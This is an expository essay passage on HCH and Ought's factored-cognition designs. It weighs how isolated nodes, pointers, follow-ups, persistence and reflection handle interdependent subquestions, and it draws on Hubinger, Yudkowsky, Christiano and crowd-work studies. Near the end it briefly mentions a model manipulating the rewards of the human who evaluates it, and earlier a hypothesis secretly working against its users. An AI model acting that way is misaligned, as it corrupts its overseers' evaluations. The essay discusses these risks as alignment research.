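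The same trick can simulate mutual adjustment. Suppose a designer and a factory manager exchange messages about a new product, and each message responds to everything written so far. A node that receives "What does the designer write in message 5?" can ask four other nodes for messages 1 to 4, then write the fifth. Those four nodes never communicate with each other, but the root gets the message the conversation would have produced. Copies of one person play both parts, so the simulation is limited to what that person knows about design and manufacturing.

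The numbering determines which answer is correct, but the correct answer can still be bad. If the organizer whose venue and date kept swapping asks for the plan after 1,000 rounds, the tree will correctly return a worthless one. To get the best plan, she has to use a strategy that searches for it, such as comparing every combination. Exponential time is enough for this search if the number of options per decision is fixed and someone can calculate each plan's value quickly. HCH could therefore find the best of the 3.5 billion plans for twenty densely linked decisions, provided that the person knows how to score them.

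### Ninety million calls for twenty steps

Let S(i) be the number of calls it takes to find the state at step i, including the call that asks for it, and C(i) the number for a cell away from the head. A state question needs one state and two cells from the step before, while a cell question needs one state and at most one cell. In the worst case

S(i) = 1 + S(i−1) + 2C(i−1) and C(i) = 1 + S(i−1) + C(i−1),

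with S(0) = C(0) = 1. Both numbers soon grow by a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, with every step.

| Steps | Calls | Distinct questions, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 168 | 36 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 |

Almost all of these calls repeat a question that another node has already asked. One person answering them in turn, at one second each, would need nearly three years for the twenty steps but less than eight minutes for the 441 distinct questions. The number of distinct questions is at most (i+1)², because each step back involves one state and adds at most two cells to those that could matter.

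The simulated conversation has the same problem. If the node for each message asks separately for all the earlier ones, the number of calls doubles with every message. Message 30 takes 2^29 calls, or about 537 million, although there are only 30 messages to write.

Yang and colleagues divide the simulation into slightly different questions, and the number of calls grows like 4^t for t steps. Since t can be exponential in the input length, the total can be doubly exponential. Storing and reusing answers reduces this to an ordinary exponential. They describe the store as an addition to the basic model, but it need not give the nodes any more context. Whoever runs the tree can keep a list of questions and answers and check it before making each new call. A node receives the same text whether an answer came from the list or from a new call.

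Reuse works only if the same question should always get the same answer. In Hubinger's proof it does, because an optimal model gives one fixed answer to each question. But in one branch a real person might reconstruct the designer's second message as a promise to use steel, and in another as a promise to use aluminium. The nodes for messages 4 and 5 would then be continuing different conversations without knowing it. Storing the first version keeps the conversation consistent, but a mistake in that version reaches every node that needs the message. If each stored answer is right 99.9% of the time and mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that all 441 are right. Without storage there would be about 93,000 wrong answers among the 93 million calls, though many of them might not affect the result.

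Isolation helps keep answers reusable, because a question's surroundings in the tree can't influence its answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how isolation affects learning by comparing models that see only the current subproblem with models that read the whole record of the computation. On problems like those in training, the full-record models needed more examples but caught up. On computations only modestly longer than the training ones, their accuracy collapsed, while the isolated models stayed accurate. A model that reads everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in training.

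In iterated distillation and amplification, the trained model largely replaces the store. Christiano relied on this in the comments on Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A commenter had pointed out that when a program searches a game tree, what it learns in one branch may be useful in another, but a tree of separate workers can't pass this information between branches. Christiano answered that a node can rerun the whole other branch as a subquestion ("just unroll the computation"). He added that the repetition wouldn't slow down training, because only a few nodes run at any time and the trained network stands in for the rest. This is a good reply if the network has learned to produce the other nodes' answers in one call. For a long simulation it might well not have, since there may be no quick way to compute the state at step one trillion.

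### What the other schemes can reach

Hubinger lists several proposals by the class that they access:

| Scheme | Class |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Strong HCH | R |

NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take longer. R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles eventually. Strong HCH reaches R because its messages can contain pointers to data of any length, so a node can work on a tape too long to fit into a question. The entries in Hubinger's list are lower bounds, so a scheme might be able to do more.

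Cross-examination allows a debater to question separate copies of the opponent, who cannot confer. For example, a short program might describe a map with 2^100 regions, and one debater might claim that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbouring regions match. The colouring is too large to write down, but the other debater can ask one copy for the colour of a region and a second copy for the colour of its neighbour. A single opponent who heard both questions could make up two different colours, but each copy hears only one question, so the copies can answer reliably only by using the same colouring, fixed in advance. If that colouring gives any two neighbouring regions the same colour, a perfect debater will ask about those two and show the judge the clash, so the judge can in effect check a colouring far too large to read.

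The colours of neighbouring regions depend on each other, but isolated copies get them right here without communicating because a debater has already found a complete colouring. The assumption of perfect play ignores how hard that colouring is to find. By contrast, the venue and month nodes have no finished plan to consult.

### Can good people run a program that none of them understands?

Two years before Hubinger's proof, Yudkowsky objected to the kind of tree it uses. Christiano had described to him a large organization of people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, none of them with any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating the symbols. The room gives sensible answers in Chinese, but the man cannot use it to order the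 food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food.

Yudkowsky argues that a person's good intentions can only affect what she understands. If kind and honest people operate the parts of a Turing machine, their kindness does not affect what the machine computes. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they can't tell when a departure would do any good.

Yudkowsky also gave a test case in which the copies start out knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by the end of their single day. He couldn't see how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus, except by running the program of a more intelligent system that they didn't understand.

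Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful computation, and said that the original problem would then remain. But he said his case didn't depend on good parts always making a good whole. In his view, a system goes wrong because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. Whether that is possible depends on how far people can break up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

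Hubinger's theorem doesn't answer the worry, because the tree in his proof is the one that worried Yudkowsky. A person at a node who has to find the symbol four cells to the right of the head at step 18 looks up a rule and returns a symbol, without knowing what the program is for. This strategy works equally well for every program, so the proof doesn't show which problems people could divide sensibly and which they could solve only by acting as computer parts. It does show that a tree of isolated nodes can compute the answer to a coupled problem. But HCH was meant to find out what a person would conclude with enough help, and in this tree nobody's judgement affects the answer after the root chooses the program.

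A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that what a group can discover depends on how long each person has to think. Large teams of scientists with a week each could plausibly make any discovery that people can make, because a newcomer might need only a day or two to absorb what others had found and could then add to it. The commenter thought that scientists with ten minutes each would have to become "human transistors". Christiano replied that people can divide up knowledge as well as work. If a theory says that reality is the one thing that satisfies both A and B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He conceded that some hypotheses may be too opaque to divide this way. But he argued that a hypothesis that was secretly working against its users would have to contain reasoning about how to do so, and he thought that other nodes could look for that reasoning as long as they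 could divide the work of understanding it.

In the same discussion, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether there had been any. Christiano said he didn't think so, and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

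## What is gained when nodes can share data and talk back?

A plain tree gets stuck on coupled subquestions when the parent doesn't know they are linked, can't list the options in advance, or would have to write a question too long for anyone to read. In its taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification, Ought describes several mechanisms that make the nodes less isolated. Together they address all three difficulties, but they also give each node more to see or keep track of.

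### Passing on data without reading it

A pointer is a reference to data that a node can pass on without reading the data itself. In Ought's notation, a person turns part of her question into a pointer by putting it in square brackets. If she asks "Does [the contract] allow a meeting on [date 2]?", her helper sees "Does #1 allow a meeting on #2?" The helper can open either pointer, or send both on to helpers of her own. A long text becomes a chain of short passages, each ending with a pointer to the next, so nobody has to read more than one passage at a time.

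This removes the obstacle of the 300-page venue contract, because the date node can ask one helper after another to look for closing days in a few pages each. The parent can also pass on an answer she hasn't read. If the venue node returns a forty-page report, she can ask "Which date is best for the venue in [the report]?"

With a shared record, both nodes can consult the same contract and list of free days instead of relying on a summary. But sharing the facts doesn't coordinate their choices, so they can still return venue 1 and date 2. Pointing to each other's answers wouldn't solve this either. In Ought's design, nobody can change data once it exists, so a question can only point to something already written. The date question can point to the venue answer, or the venue question to the date answer, but not both. Pointers alone therefore handle sequential interdependence, and the parent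 still has to decide which question comes first.

### Returning to the same helper

In weak HCH, a parent can't ask a helper anything more once she has answered. Ought adds follow-up messages, an idea it credits to Christiano's strong HCH. A parent who creates a helper receives a pointer to her, say @1. Sending a question to @1 returns an answer and a second pointer, @2, to the helper as she is after answering. In Ought's example, someone asks how large a football field is and then sends @2 the question "What about a soccer field?", which would make little sense to a helper with no memory of the first question.

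The old pointer, @1, still refers to the helper as she was before she heard anything, so the parent can return to that state. Programmers call this style functional, meaning that an operation creates a new version of the data and leaves the old one unchanged.

Saved states reduce the time needed to get conditional answers. Suppose a helper needs 12 minutes to find out who is free on which days, and 1 more minute to choose a date for a given venue. With ten venues, ten new helpers would need 130 minutes in total. With saved states, one helper does the research and the parent sends ten separate questions to the same saved version of her, which takes 22 minutes in total. The version that answers about venue 2 has not seen the question about venue 1, so the ten answers cannot influence one another. A plain tree could save some of this work with written notes, but only if the helper who did the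 research knew what to write down.

Follow-ups also help when nobody can list the options in advance. If the date rules out the venue the helper suggested, the parent can ask whether the helper passed over another building, or whether the first one would open specially. In Thompson's example of research and manufacturing, an objection from the factory may lead to a design nobody had listed.

Messages can carry pointers to helpers as well as to data, so the parent doesn't have to relay everything herself. Ought imagines a message that asks one helper to have two others debate a question and then report their arguments. The organizer could likewise ask the venue helper for a complete plan and give her a pointer to the date helper. The two would exchange proposals while they worked, which is close to what Thompson meant by mutual adjustment.

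Saved states complicate this. Say @5 is the date helper after she has done her own research and prefers date 2. The venue helper talks to @5 and persuades her to accept date 1, which creates a new version, @6.

| Pointer | Who has it | What the date helper remembers | Her date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| @5 | parent and venue helper | her research | date 2 |
| @6 | venue helper | her research and the conversation | date 1 |

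If the parent now asks @5 for the date, she gets date 2, because that version of the helper never took part in the conversation. She has to take the date from the venue helper's reply instead.

She could also send each helper a pointer to the other, but this would start two conversations, each between one helper and a saved copy of the other. If both good plans were worth 10, the venue helper's conversation might settle on venue 1 with date 1, and the date helper's on venue 2 with date 2. A parent who then combined venue 1 with date 2 would again have a worthless plan. It is safer for one helper to run a single conversation and report both the venue and the date. If the venue helper runs it, the date helper is in effect working for the venue helper, so the structure is still a tree.

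Nobody can save and reload a person's mental state, so Ought lets different people answer the messages to one helper, with the written workspace as their only shared memory. When people staff the tree, a follow-up therefore amounts to a new question with the old notes attached. Language models come closer to the ideal because software can store the text of an exchange and continue it in several directions.

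### Why changes go through the parent

In the functional design, as in a plain tree, a worker's duty is simply to return whatever most helps the person who asked. Even a helper with a memory can affect the rest of the tree only through her replies.

Suppose instead that every node could write in one shared calendar. The date node enters date 2. A catering node in another branch reads the entry and chooses a caterer who is free that day. Then the date node learns that venue 1 is closed on date 2 and changes the entry to date 1. This helps the organizer, but the catering node has already replied, and its parent doesn't know that the caterer may be unavailable on the new date. The date node could reasonably have left the entry alone, warned everyone who had read it, or marked it as provisional from the start, provided everyone followed the same convention. An office team has time to develop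 a convention, but a worker who arrives for 15 minutes would have to learn it before she used the calendar.

A changing calendar also makes individual steps harder to check. To see why the catering node picked that caterer, a reviewer would need to find out what the calendar showed at the time. In the functional design, the catering question contains a pointer to one fixed version of the calendar, which the reviewer can open.

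Some things change when people use them. For example, a booking clerk who has let a room to one node can't let it to another. For such cases, Ought suggests a pointer that nodes can't copy. A node that hands the pointer to a helper loses access to it, and sending a message uses up the pointer and returns a new one. Only one node at a time could then deal with the clerk, which would prevent double bookings, though that node could still book the wrong room.

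### What people mean by "strong HCH"

Writers differ on which of these ideas the name "strong HCH" covers. Ought uses it for the source of follow-up messages and treats pointers to data as a separate mechanism. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger uses it for a tree whose messages can contain pointers to text of any length. The proof of the tree's greater computing power relies only on these pointers.

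Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work, describes a looser version of strong HCH, in which people can communicate directly and can read and write a shared external memory. According to a note at the start of the FAQ, Christiano had no major disagreements with it, though he might have put many small points differently.

Direct communication fits Ought's version well enough, since a node with a pointer to another node can send it messages. But it must first be given that pointer, and the reply comes from a saved copy of the other node. The shared memory is harder to reconcile with Ought's version. Zhu and Ought agree if writing to it means adding a new version and passing on a pointer to that version. But if writing changes what other nodes will find when they next look, strong HCH has the calendar problem. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about how people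 would build up knowledge in such a memory.

The unqualified name "HCH" is also ambiguous. Zhu reports that most people take it to mean weak HCH, while Christiano had come to use it for strong HCH. A claim that HCH can coordinate two subquestions may therefore be true of one version and false of the other. How well a version can handle coupled subquestions depends most on whether a node can return to the same helper and whether its messages can refer to other helpers. The dialogue that Ought traces to strong HCH allows both, while Hubinger's version adds only pointers to text.

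### Revising a shared draft

So far a worker can add to her workspace but not alter it. Ought's next mechanism allows edits. A workspace might have labelled slots, and a worker who asks a new subquestion can specify which slot the answer should overwrite. The organizer's workspace would have one slot for the venue and one for the date. A worker who sees that "venue 1" clashes with "date 2" can replace the date. A series of workers can improve the plan this way even if each makes only one change.

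This is a form of repeated revision with both halves of the plan in view, whereas the isolated venue and date nodes never see both. It doesn't let changes spread to other branches of the tree, because whoever asked for the plan sees only the reply.

But overwriting can destroy the reasons for a choice. Suppose one worker replaces date 2 with date 1 because venue 1 is closed on date 2. The next worker finds that more people are free on date 2 and changes it back. A note about the closure would prevent this, as long as nobody deleted it. Ought points out that edits widen the gap between one person who works for 15 minutes and a series of people who each see only the latest version. It suggests no longer trying to imitate one continuous worker and instead giving each person 15 minutes to make a single change.

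### Reopening finished questions

An edited workspace still closes when its worker replies, so any mistake in the reply stays. Ought worries that one bad answer can spoil everything above it, and its remedy is to keep every workspace open after the first reply. Each starts with an answer such as "I don't know", and workers return to it repeatedly to make a small improvement, or to pass if they can't see one.

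Changes spread by means of a "stale" mark, which means that a workspace needs another look. When an answer changes, the system marks the parent as stale. When a parent rewrites a subquestion, the system marks that child. The organizer's problem might go like this:

| Step | Workspace | Change | Marked stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Venue | "I don't know" becomes venue 1 | Parent |
| 2 | Date | "I don't know" becomes date 2 | Parent |
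| 3 | Parent | Date question becomes "Which date is best at venue 1?" | Date |
| 4 | Date | Date 2 becomes date 1 | Parent |
| 5 | Parent | "I don't know" becomes venue 1 on date 1 | Whoever asked |

A parent in a plain tree can go through much the same steps with new helpers. With persistence, the parent can also respond to information that arrives late. If a worker discovers after step 5 that venue 1 has flooded, the change marks the parent as stale, and the parent can reopen the date question with its notes intact. In a plain tree, the venue node would already have finished, and nobody would look at its answer again.

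The news still has to travel up the tree to the lowest common ancestor, the lowest node with both questions beneath it, and then back down. If the venue and date questions each sit three levels below that ancestor, five workspaces lie between them. The worker at each must notice that the change matters and include it in her answer or in a new subquestion. If one of them summarizes "venue 1 has flooded" as "some problems with the venue", news of the flood may not reach the date question.

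The revisions also don't always settle. Ought suggests that repeatedly going through all the workspaces may be good enough if the only concern is reaching good answers eventually, but that seems optimistic for coupled choices. If the parent rewrites both questions on every pass, the plan can alternate forever between the two worthless pairs, just as in a plain tree. Spreadsheets recalculate in a similar way, and they normally warn the user about circular references for this reason. A worker at the parent could break the cycle by asking for the venue and date together, but she would first have to notice the cycle, and the latest version of the workspace might not show that the same plan had come up before.

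Persistence also means that someone has to choose which workspace to work on next. In the simpler schemes, only one workspace at a time is waiting for a worker. With persistence, people could usefully work on any of them, and nobody who sees only one workspace can choose well. Ought had a related problem with Mosaic, its web app for answering questions in a tree. It had planned for human managers to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, and it replaced them with an automatic scheduler. The scheduler keeps two people from working in the same workspace at once, spreads effort evenly over the top-level questions, and puts subquestions before their parents.

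Answering subquestions first settles the order between a parent and a child, but not between siblings such as the venue and the date, whose order can determine whether the plan is worth 10 or 6. In the long run, Ought would prefer to have the question-answering system itself make the scheduling decision, by asking it which workspace a particular user should see next. Whoever answered would need to know which open questions affect each other, and context-free nodes don't have that information.

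### Looking at the whole tree

Reflection, the most far-reaching mechanism, gives a node a pointer to the computation tree. The node can then ask helpers about the tree as it would ask them about a book. Ought's example questions include which kinds of work used up the budget and whether any part of the tree searched through more than a million options.

The pointer may cover only the work below the node, or it may also include the node's ancestors. Ought describes a node that doesn't know which unit of measurement its parent wants. If the node can access its ancestors, it can ask a helper to look at the context and say which unit would be most useful, without sending a question back to its parent.

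The date node could use the same command to discover that its parent has also asked about the venue. If the venue node has already chosen venue 1, the date node can pick date 1. If the venue question is still open, it can return a date for each venue. This can fail if both nodes look at the same moment and each tries to fit in with the other. The venue node expects date 2 and switches to venue 2, while the date node expects venue 1 and switches to date 1. The resulting plan, venue 2 on date 1, is worthless again, even though both nodes knew about the link. They would do better if each looked for the best complete plan and reported its own half, which works if only one plan is best.

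Reflection is the only one of these mechanisms aimed at dependencies that nobody has noticed. A node near the top could ask "Do any two questions in [the tree] depend on each other's answers?" and so provide some oversight of the whole tree. This may take an enormous amount of work. Ought's scheme with 10,101 people has about 51 million pairs of nodes. Helpers could dismiss most of these in large groups, but they would need a good idea of which groups were safe to dismiss.

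Ought recognizes a bootstrapping problem. If many people who each see a small part of a large computation could reason well about the whole, they could use that ability to repair the tree. But a large computation is itself a hard problem whose parts may depend on each other, so the tree may need the repairs before it can do this reasoning. Affable, a later Ought prototype, keeps its entire state in a database partly so that developers could add reflection, but they had not yet added it when Ought described the prototype.

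### What a reviewer has to read

Each mechanism gives a reviewer more to read than the question and the answers below it.

| What nodes can do | What else the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- |
| Open pointers | The data that the node opened |
| Return to a helper | The helper's earlier exchanges |
| Edit a workspace | The version that the worker saw, if anyone kept it |
| Reopen finished questions | The versions of the answers that were current at the time |
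| Inspect the tree | Every part of the tree that the node opened |

Checking a node that can see shared data may take only a little more reading. Software can record each pointer that a node opens, and a date node that opened only its sister's question is nearly as easy to check as an isolated one. Designers can also cap how much text nodes share, as Ought did in Mosaic by limiting how many characters could enter and leave a workspace. But a tight cap brings back the original problem if the link between two questions takes more than a few lines to explain.

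Added context also makes it harder to reuse stored answers. Once a node can see its ancestors, "Which date is best?" may have a different right answer at each place in the tree. Training a model to imitate the nodes becomes harder for the same reason, since the question alone no longer determines the correct output.

Unopened pointers have the opposite effect, because a step taken without looking behind a pointer is valid whatever is there. Ought reports that Derek Elkins, the developer of Affable, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and that the software could then use the stored steps to evaluate any other expression without human help. Steps are harder to reuse when choosing a date, because the best date depends on the venue. Some node has to open the pointer to the venue, and the date it returns is good only for that venue.

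## Is the root questioner a manager?

The root questioner has part of a manager's job. She decides how to split the question and what to do with the answers. She has no contact with the work in between in weak HCH, and only some in strong HCH. In both versions, the person who has to reconcile two answers that depend on each other may be much further down the tree and may never have seen the original question.

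### Six jobs in two versions of HCH

A manager whose staff depend on each other's results does roughly six things to coordinate them. She divides the work, sets the interfaces (what each part has to deliver, and in what form), hears about unforeseen problems, watches work in progress, changes the division if it turns out badly, and settles conflicts.

| Job | Root in weak HCH | Root in strong HCH |
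| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide the work | Yes | Yes |
| Set interfaces | Yes, in the wording of each question | Yes, and she can clarify them later |
| Hear about problems | Only in a helper's one answer | In any reply, after which the helper can carry on |
| Watch work in progress | No | No, but she can ask for drafts |
| Change the division | Yes, with new helpers | Yes, with the same helpers |
| Settle conflicts | Yes, between the answers she receives | Yes, and she can ask helpers to negotiate |

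The first job, splitting the question, is harder than it looks. In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an introduction to two proposals for aligning AI, the human at the top of the tree is called Hannah, and her subquestions must meet two conditions. Each must be easy enough for her helpers to answer, and the answers together must settle the original question. Subquestions that depend on each other can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, "Which venue is best?" and "Which date is best?" are both easier than planning the whole meeting, but the two answers may not combine into a usable plan.

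Hannah may also not be clever enough to find a good split even if one exists. According to the guide, she could ask her helpers for a good way to decompose the question, or developers could train a separate model to do it. In debate, by contrast, the AI debaters choose which part of an argument to examine, and the human acts more like a judge than a manager, having at most to decide whether a split is valid.

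Problems reach the root only through replies. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver imagines a helper who reports "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." In weak HCH, that helper's work ends with the reply. The root can write a better question, but a new helper has to start from the beginning. In strong HCH, the date helper could reply that the answer depends on which building the organizer has in mind, and continue once the building is known.

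The root can't watch her helpers work in either version. In the idealized tree, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains, time freezes for a node when she asks a question and resumes when the answer is ready. So the root never has unfinished work to look at, and nobody can interrupt her with a warning. In strong HCH, the closest she can get is to ask a helper to stop after five minutes and report, then tell the same helper to go on or change direction.

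The same problem arises with news from outside the tree. If the main speaker cancels while the tree is planning the meeting, the root cannot find out. Ought suggests starting a new root question with a pointer to all outside information received so far, and rerunning the whole computation. If the workspaces persist, only those that used the changed information need to be revisited.

The root controls how much effort goes into each part through the budget she passes on with each subquestion. In Ought's taxonomy, she gets back whatever the helper doesn't use, and with persistent workspaces she can start with a small budget and add to it later. An organizer could set a small budget for a quick look at venues and dates, see that they clash, and only then allocate more to the combinations that might work.

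Managers also assess and reward people, but Ought removes that part of the job by assuming that workers are well motivated. For real workers, Ought proposes occasionally using the system itself to study one contribution in depth, with the question "What should the reward for contribution #1 be?"

### Several people may share the root's work

Real helpers take time, and the root can't be frozen while they work. If her clock keeps running, the entire tree has to finish within her 15 minutes. Ought considers three ways around this:

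- It could stop the clock while she waits. But she can go on thinking, so she gets more than 15 minutes.
- It could stop the clock and bring in a new worker whenever an answer arrives. Each worker then knows only what the previous ones wrote down.
- It could make her write a simple program in advance that combines the answers. She then never sees the answers herself.

Ought prefers the second option. Several people then take the role of root questioner in turn. One person splits the question, another reads the answer about the venue, and a third may have to combine it with the date. The person who notices a clash didn't choose the split and may not know the reason for it. Under the third option, there may be nobody to notice a clash unless the program checks for one.

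Ought also describes *meta-execution*, Christiano's idea for dividing the root's work much further. Whenever a person would normally choose the next step, the system instead asks a second tree, "What action should we take in context #1?" The context is hidden behind pointers, and the people in the second tree open only the pieces they need. So even the decision to ask about the venue first could come from many people, none of whom has read the whole question. Somebody still has to choose each step in the second tree, but those steps are about how to make the decision, and no single person manages the whole process.

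### Where two answers meet

Even when one person fills the root's post, she may not be the one who coordinates. Suppose a learned society uses a tree to plan its year:

```
Plan the society's year
 ├─ Plan the spring meeting
 │   ├─ Which venue?
 │   └─ Which date?
 └─ Plan the journal
     ├─ Which printer?
     └─ When does the spring issue appear?
```

The lowest common ancestor of the venue and date questions is "Plan the spring meeting". The person there can merge the two questions, ask for conditional answers or run several rounds. The root questioner sees only a plan for the meeting and needn't know that there was ever a problem.

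Suppose the society also wants to hand out the spring issue at the meeting, and would move either date to make this possible. The meeting date and the publication date are then coupled too, but their lowest common ancestor is the root. The person who plans the meeting can match the venue to the date and still choose a date three weeks before the issue is ready. In an office she would phone whoever runs the journal, but in weak HCH she can't contact that person or ask her own parent. The root has to spot the clash and ask a new question about the meeting, with a later date as a condition. The old venue may be closed by then, so the new helper has to choose the venue again.

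How much of this work the root has to do depends on how well the split follows the links between subquestions. If the root has 100 helpers and each of them has 100 more, two of the 10,000 bottom questions picked at random have the root as their lowest common ancestor about 99% of the time, and share a parent the other 1%. The root's share is about 90% with ten helpers for each node, and slightly more than half with two.

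So if links between questions fell at random in a wide tree, the root would have to handle nearly all of them. Thompson's advice to group reciprocally interdependent positions together prevents this, because someone lower in the tree then handles the links. But the root has to make the first split before anyone has worked on the parts, and a bad split leaves her with conflicts that nobody below her can see.

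### How much fits through one node

The lowest common ancestor can coordinate only through messages, and those may be short. If designers cap each message at *c* characters in either direction, one round carries at most *c* characters down to one side and *c* back up. Over *r* rounds, the ancestor and each side can exchange at most

2*rc*

characters. Ought suggested a limit of 400 characters after its experiments with a limit of 90 seconds per workspace, which made people frantic. With 400 characters and, say, five rounds, the total is 2 × 5 × 400 = 4,000 characters for each side, or somewhat under 700 words. It doesn't matter how many people work below. Everything they find out about venues has to pass through the ancestor's link to that side.

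Less than that passes from one side to the other. If the ancestor questions both sides at the same time, the venue side's first answer can't reach the date side before round 2, and its fifth answer never reaches it. The date side therefore receives at most 1,600 characters about venues, and the same messages must also contain the questions.

Weak HCH uses these messages less effectively because each round has a new helper. In round 5, the date helper sees only that round's 400-character message, not the previous four. In strong HCH, the same helper could have received all five messages by then, a total of 2,000 characters.

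Five replies are just enough for a table of ten halls and ten dates. A line such as "Hall A, 3 June: 7" takes about 20 characters, so one message holds 20 lines and the table's 100 lines use up all five replies. If the best choice also depends on which of ten caterers is free, the table has 1,000 lines and needs 50 replies. The ancestor could ask several helpers for different parts of the table, but she would still have to read every part. The limit may be stricter than this, since Ought describes 400 characters as the most that a workspace can read or write. If that covers everything the ancestor reads from both sides in five rounds, each answer can be only 40 characters long.

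Pointers get around the cap, since a short message can refer to a report of any length, but they don't change how much anyone can read. At 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 4,000 words in 15 minutes. An ancestor who forwards two long reports unread can't tell whether they clash, so she has to ask someone else to compare them, and that person may have to split the comparison into smaller questions. This should work well for a clash that shows up on one page, such as one over a closing day. It is less promising when the clash depends on twenty small facts scattered over both reports.

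The root of a large tree sees only a tiny part of what the others have done. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that a tree of about this size could "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, but the root reads only ten answers. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels. It would have been useful to know how he pictured the root's day, but he didn't answer there.

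### Ought's attempt to use human managers

Ought first planned to have human managers assign the work in Mosaic, but dropped this plan in favour of an automatic scheduler. The plan would have put a person in charge of a tree, though not as its root. Ought was in a good position to run experiments with many users only once it had the scheduler.

Ought doesn't explain why the managers' job was harder than expected, but the pace may have been part of the reason. Its later experiments had seven to ten participants, and in most of them each person had 90 seconds per workspace. A manager would have had to hand out a new workspace every 9 to 13 seconds while the tree kept changing.

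This is only weak evidence about the root questioner. Ought's software replaced a dispatcher, who chooses the next piece of work, and it could do this with simple rules that ignore what the questions mean. Deciding that the venue and the date belong together is a different task, which Ought left to the people in the tree.

Participants also did some of their managing outside the tree, where they discussed strategy in a chat and collected proposals for norms, such as whether to return unused time or spend all of it. Ought said that norms mattered a lot, but that participants did not yet follow them consistently. It also came to prefer a group whose membership stayed mostly the same, so that the group could learn how to split questions. The people in weak HCH can't hold such discussions, so they share only the conventions they started with.

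### When the helper is better than the human

A manager usually knows less than her specialists about their own subjects, but she is still useful because she sees the work of several of them. In iterated distillation and amplification, the gap between Hannah and the model could become much wider. The model improves with each loop and she doesn't, so after enough loops it may be better than she is at everything, including splitting questions.

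The root questioner still contributes something if her helper forgets each question after answering it, because only she has seen all the answers. In strong HCH, the helper remembers too. In a comment on Christiano's *Benign model-free RL* (2018), a post about training AI by repeated amplification, a reader asked why the human should manage anything if the helper is already stronger than she is and she can return to it. She could give it the whole question and keep asking the same copy to make progress.

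The reader argued that this would remove factored cognition from the scheme. During training, only the top split happens. The lower levels exist only to the extent that the model has learned to imitate a person who splits questions. If Hannah stops splitting questions, the model has no splitting to imitate, and the scheme becomes one model, with plenty of time to think, overseeing the training of the next. The reader thought that such a scheme might also work. Developers could avoid it by telling Hannah not to rely on a single helper, but they would be giving up capability in exchange for security.

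Nobody replied to the comment under the post. Coupled subquestions strengthen the worry because they give Hannah a good reason to do what the reader describes. A helper who remembers choosing venue 1 is unlikely to choose date 2, but two separate helpers may well choose that pair. If Hannah always does what the reader describes, she becomes more like a client than a manager.

One answer is that Hannah is there for her judgement more than for her ability. Christiano wanted the human and the model together to become more capable without acquiring new preferences. His post also warns that a model advising the human whose evaluations determine its reward could manipulate that reward, which would then encourage more manipulation. He proposed that she sometimes work without the model's help, or use an older version of it. These points give her a reason to keep some of the work even if she does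 it worse, but they don't show that she should keep the coordination of subquestions.

### Crowd workers with and without a manager

Researchers who study crowd work, in which people do small paid tasks online, have tried such trees with someone in charge. In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) built a system in which workers split a complex job into smaller tasks and other workers solved them. The requester, who had posted the job, could watch the plan grow in real time, change tasks and solutions, and ask for new ones. In two evaluations, the crowd was only partly successful when it planned without supervision, and quality improved substantially when the requester intervened.

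Turkomatic's unsupervised mode resembles a plain question tree, so the improvement under a requester's supervision is a point in favour of having a manager. But the requester could see the entire plan while people were working on it, and could step in at any level without going through the nodes in between. The root of a plain tree can do neither, and in HCH only reflection comes close to giving the root such a view. The improvement may have come from these extra powers.

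Fixed plans have trouble with interdependent work even when they start out sensible. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine used chat logs, survey answers and finished work to study 22 workers in six crowd teams, each of which had a workflow for a complex web development project. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also kept workers from changing their plans when the project required it. The researchers suspect that this is a basic limit of workflows and not the result of unimaginative design. Six teams are too few to establish that, and a question tree isn't quite a fixed workflow, because any parent can change her next question after reading an answer. The finding applies most directly to the version in which the root writes a program in advance and never sees the answers.

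*Flash Organizations* (2017), by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, describes an alternative that looks more like a company. The researchers gave crowd workers roles, teams and a hierarchy, and let them change both the work and the division of labour during the project. Workers made these changes through a system modelled on version control, which programmers use to propose and merge edits to shared code. The organizations completed open-ended projects in product design, software development and game production, which crowds with fixed workflows had been unable to do. The study was a deployment without a controlled comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the managers from that of the teams or the roles. But a worker who found a fault in the division of labour could propose a new one while the project was still running, whereas a helper in weak HCH can only mention the fault in her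 answer and hope that her parent passes it on.

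## What did experiments with people show?

Ought's experiments came closer to HCH than the crowd-work systems did, because Ought strictly limited how long each person could work or how much they could read. People solved some problems under these limits, but usually slowly. No experiment directly tested subquestions that depend on each other, since none compared tasks whose parts need each other's results with tasks whose parts don't.

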